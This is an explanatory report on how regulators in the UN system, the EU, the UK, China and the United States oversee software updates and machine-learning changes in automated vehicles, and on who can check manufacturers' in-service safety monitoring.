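UN Regulation No. 156, which took effect in 2021, covers software updates for cars approved under the UN system. The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its software update management system, the procedures it uses to plan, check and record updates. Before each release, it must identify the cars that will receive the software and confirm that the new version is compatible with their hardware. It must also identify which other systems the change could affect and assess whether it alters anything an authority has approved.

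If a change to a vehicle affects its existing approval, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority. The authority can extend that approval, with or without further tests, or the change may need a new one. A redesigned music menu needs neither, but a retrained perception network in an approved driving system is much more likely to need one or the other, because it can alter how the car responds in almost any scene.

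A version identifier called RXSWIN links the software in a car to its approval. The X stands for the number of the regulation, so the identifier for lane-keeping systems approved under Regulation 157 is R157SWIN. An inspector can read the identifier from the car and check it against the manufacturer's records. The manufacturer must change it when an update leads to an extension of the approval or a new approval, but not for every release. Two cars with the same identifier may therefore run slightly different software, so a company that compares crash rates between versions needs a more detailed record.

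Regulation 156 also requires the car to restore the previous software version or enter a safe state if an update stops halfway through installation. This requirement does not protect against an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive worse.

The procedure relies heavily on the manufacturer's first assessment. Waymo's school-bus fault shows how hard that assessment can be. Regulation 156 did not apply to that release. If it had, Waymo would have been required to look for links between the changed predictions and other features, but its engineers might still have missed the one behind this fault.

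UNECE's working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) is still adjusting the rules. In September 2026 it adopted amendments to Regulation 156 on software identification and updates, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The work list for the next phase of Regulation 185 also includes "system updates and thresholds", so the size of change that requires fresh scrutiny remains undecided.

### The debate on cars that learn individually

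Regulation 156 is workable because thousands of cars share one version of the software. If 1,000 cars each retrained their networks every night, they would produce 365,000 versions in a year, and no authority could examine them all.

GRVA discussed AI in February 2021, when Russia proposed treating it as ordinary software with no design requirements of its own. Russia's expert also argued that the performance of AI systems was impossible to verify. CLEPA, the association of European parts suppliers, disagreed and pointed to statistical methods and to black-box testing, which checks a system's outputs without examining its inner workings. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021), CLEPA also raised continuous learning at the level of the vehicle identification number, meaning in one car rather than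 the whole fleet, as a problem that regulators still had to address.

The positions were clearer by September 2022. FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, preferred supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and called this a conservative position. OICA, which represents car manufacturers, agreed with FIA on online learning and supported GRVA's view that a new version of AI software relevant to approval needs approval under Regulation 156 before deployment. The International Telecommunication Union's expert wanted developers to freeze and test the software first, while the US expert questioned whether AI needed regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

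Fleet learning fits this view easily because a company can collect data from its cars, retrain a model, freeze it and seek approval before release. A car that changes its own approval-relevant network overnight conflicts with it, because each new version is deployed before anyone has examined it.

Progress since then has been slow. In March 2024, UNECE's forum discussed a draft resolution with guidance on AI. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, a 2025 proposal for a working group on AI warned that approval authorities lacked a frame of reference for auditing how companies develop such systems. In January 2026 the group was still working on definitions and collecting use cases. Canada's representative encouraged it to engage with industry and not to consider the subject mature enough for regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA*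 (2026).

In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed regulating AI through an audited management system that covers data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. Authorities would then not need to give new approval for each model update. Japan instead proposed that month to identify the issues with end-to-end systems, in which one model does everything from perception to decisions, before amending any rules. It listed the difficulty of reproducing these systems' behaviour and of finding the cause of a crash.

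The Dutch approach would suit companies that release software often. It could in principle extend to learning on the vehicle if an authority approved the learning procedure instead of each result. That is reasonable for recalibrating a camera within fixed limits, but much harder to justify for changing network weights, because a sound procedure can still make the vehicle drive worse, as the experiments on continual learning showed.

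The UN has not yet agreed on a rule written for learning in individual cars. The work list for Regulation 185 includes "software parameter adaptation", which could cover both recalibration and retraining. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group responsible first meets on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its final drafts.

### The EU, the UK, China and the United States

The EU has approved fully automated vehicles under Regulation 2022/1426 since 2022, but only in small series of up to 1,500 registrations a year for each type. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* lifted this limit only for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h. It also requires manufacturers to make safety management arrangements with the suppliers and service providers involved in developing, building or deploying the system. For valet parking, the operating manual must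 include a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD, such as a new car park layout.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", responsible for how its cars drive. The government must monitor the general safety of authorised vehicles, and it can issue compliance notices, impose fines, or suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The *Safety Monitoring Framework* from TRL, a British transport research company, proposes dividing the daily work of monitoring. An authority would assess the car's monitoring capability at type approval, the manufacturer would write a manual setting out the monitoring requirements, and the operator would turn these into duties in its own safety case. This division makes sense for a robotaxi service, where the company that cleans the sensors may not be the one that designed them.

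China helped write the UN rules and has drawn up a national regulation based on the draft of GTR 26, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A separate notice from two Chinese government agencies in February 2025 requires manufacturers to file over-the-air updates with the industry ministry before releasing them.

The United States relies mostly on oversight after release. NHTSA explained in its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) that it had preferred making recommendations and removing regulatory barriers because it expected automated vehicles to remain in testing for several more years. Robotaxis now carry paying passengers, but the federal government still does not approve driving software. Companies must report certain crashes, and NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls.

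One advantage of this is that Waymo could correct its school-bus fault without waiting for a federal authority to approve the new version. But the faulty version needed no approval either, and the agency usually learns of a problem only after cars have made the mistake on public roads.

NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, and one possible chapter covers continuous safety monitoring after deployment. The public can comment until 31 July 2027. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy GTR 26 into its regulations, though the text may influence what American regulators regard as good evidence.

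### What the voluntary standards add

Engineering standards give more detail on how to monitor cars in the field. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example when a camera works but its software cannot interpret smoke. It calls such weaknesses functional insufficiencies, a term NHTSA has also used. The standard requires a process for finding previously unknown hazardous scenes while cars are in service, and for reassessing the risk when they appear.

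ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, takes a similar approach to AI components. It covers both a model and its training data, and extends the safety work into operation, where changed inputs or retraining can undermine the original evidence. UL 4600 calls for independent assessment as well as safety performance indicators, but it does not set a pass mark for driving.

All three are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. They help an auditor decide what to ask, but the manufacturer still chooses most of the thresholds.

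### Flexible safety cases or fixed pass marks

Regulators disagree about how much of this choice to leave with manufacturers. The Japanese co-chair of the UN drafting group explained in March 2026 that the new rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-fail tests. CLEPA, the suppliers' association, praises the framework in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) as outcome-oriented and technology-neutral, meaning it does not favour one kind of sensor or software.

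Flexibility also has a good technical argument behind it, because fixed track tests cover few scenes and engineers can tune the software to pass them. A limit on the rate of fatal crashes would avoid this problem but would be impossible to check before approval. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below one per 100 million miles. That is more than Waymo's driverless fleet had driven by the end of June 2026.

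One argument for fixed pass marks is that they are fairer and more predictable. If every company writes its own safety argument, two authorities can reach different conclusions about the same car, and a company with skilled writers may do better than one with a safer product. Outsiders also struggle to judge a claim such as "free from unreasonable risk", especially when a company keeps its targets private, as Waymo does for the release criteria that Favarò and colleagues describe.

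Sidley explains that US federal vehicle safety standards have to be specific and objective. This suits a system in which manufacturers certify their own cars, because a company needs to be able to work out whether it complies.

The EU's valet parking rules show where fixed tests work well. Cars in a car park move slowly and meet a limited range of situations, so a list of scenarios can cover much of what could go wrong. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for these scenarios, which include an object behind a curve on a ramp. The system must avoid colliding with anything in its path. However, the manufacturer specifies the smallest object that the car must detect, so the test depends partly on what the manufacturer declares.

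Fixed pass marks would suit sensor monitoring better than they suit driving as a whole. An authority could place a standard sandblasted panel over a lidar, or a metal-mesh panel over a radar, and measure how long the car takes to respond. Under a one-minute limit, the production car that took about 15 minutes to report its covered radar would have failed. The safety case could then deal with unfamiliar scenes, for which nobody can write a complete list of tests.

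### Who can check the manufacturer's monitoring

Under the UN rules, the approval authority is the main outside check. It can audit the company, assess its simulations and ask for demonstrations or further tests. In practice it will see only some of the evidence. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle engineering company, proposed giving the regulator a safety case report because the complete safety case could be impractical to scrutinise. This is sensible if the authority can ask for the underlying data, but relying on the summary alone is risky.

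In September 2026 the UK identified requirements in Regulation 185 that have no provisions for assessing them. British officials also explained that a paragraph on the competence of approval authorities applies only to the authority that grants the approval, so a country that accepts the certificate depends on the competence of an authority it does not control.

Responsibility becomes less clear if a supplier sells the same driving system to several car makers. The UK has considered letting the supplier get separate approval for the system, which would avoid repeated assessments. But it warned that legal responsibility could be uncertain and that companies might withhold information from one another. For example, a supplier might know the limits of its perception software, while only the car maker knows that the bumper has changed.

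Checks are strongest when some evidence comes from outside the company. Police reports, insurance claims and traffic citations can reveal events that a manufacturer's monitoring missed or misclassified. NHTSA can also demand internal documents, as it has in its Tesla investigation. In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, advocacy director Stefano Ammirati described the UN rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

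The hardest events to check are those that leave no outside record, such as when the system fails to detect a pedestrian who then steps out of the way. An auditor could have independent reviewers label a random sample of the fleet's raw recordings. This would be expensive, and it would work only if the company had kept recordings from ordinary driving as well as those its monitors had flagged.
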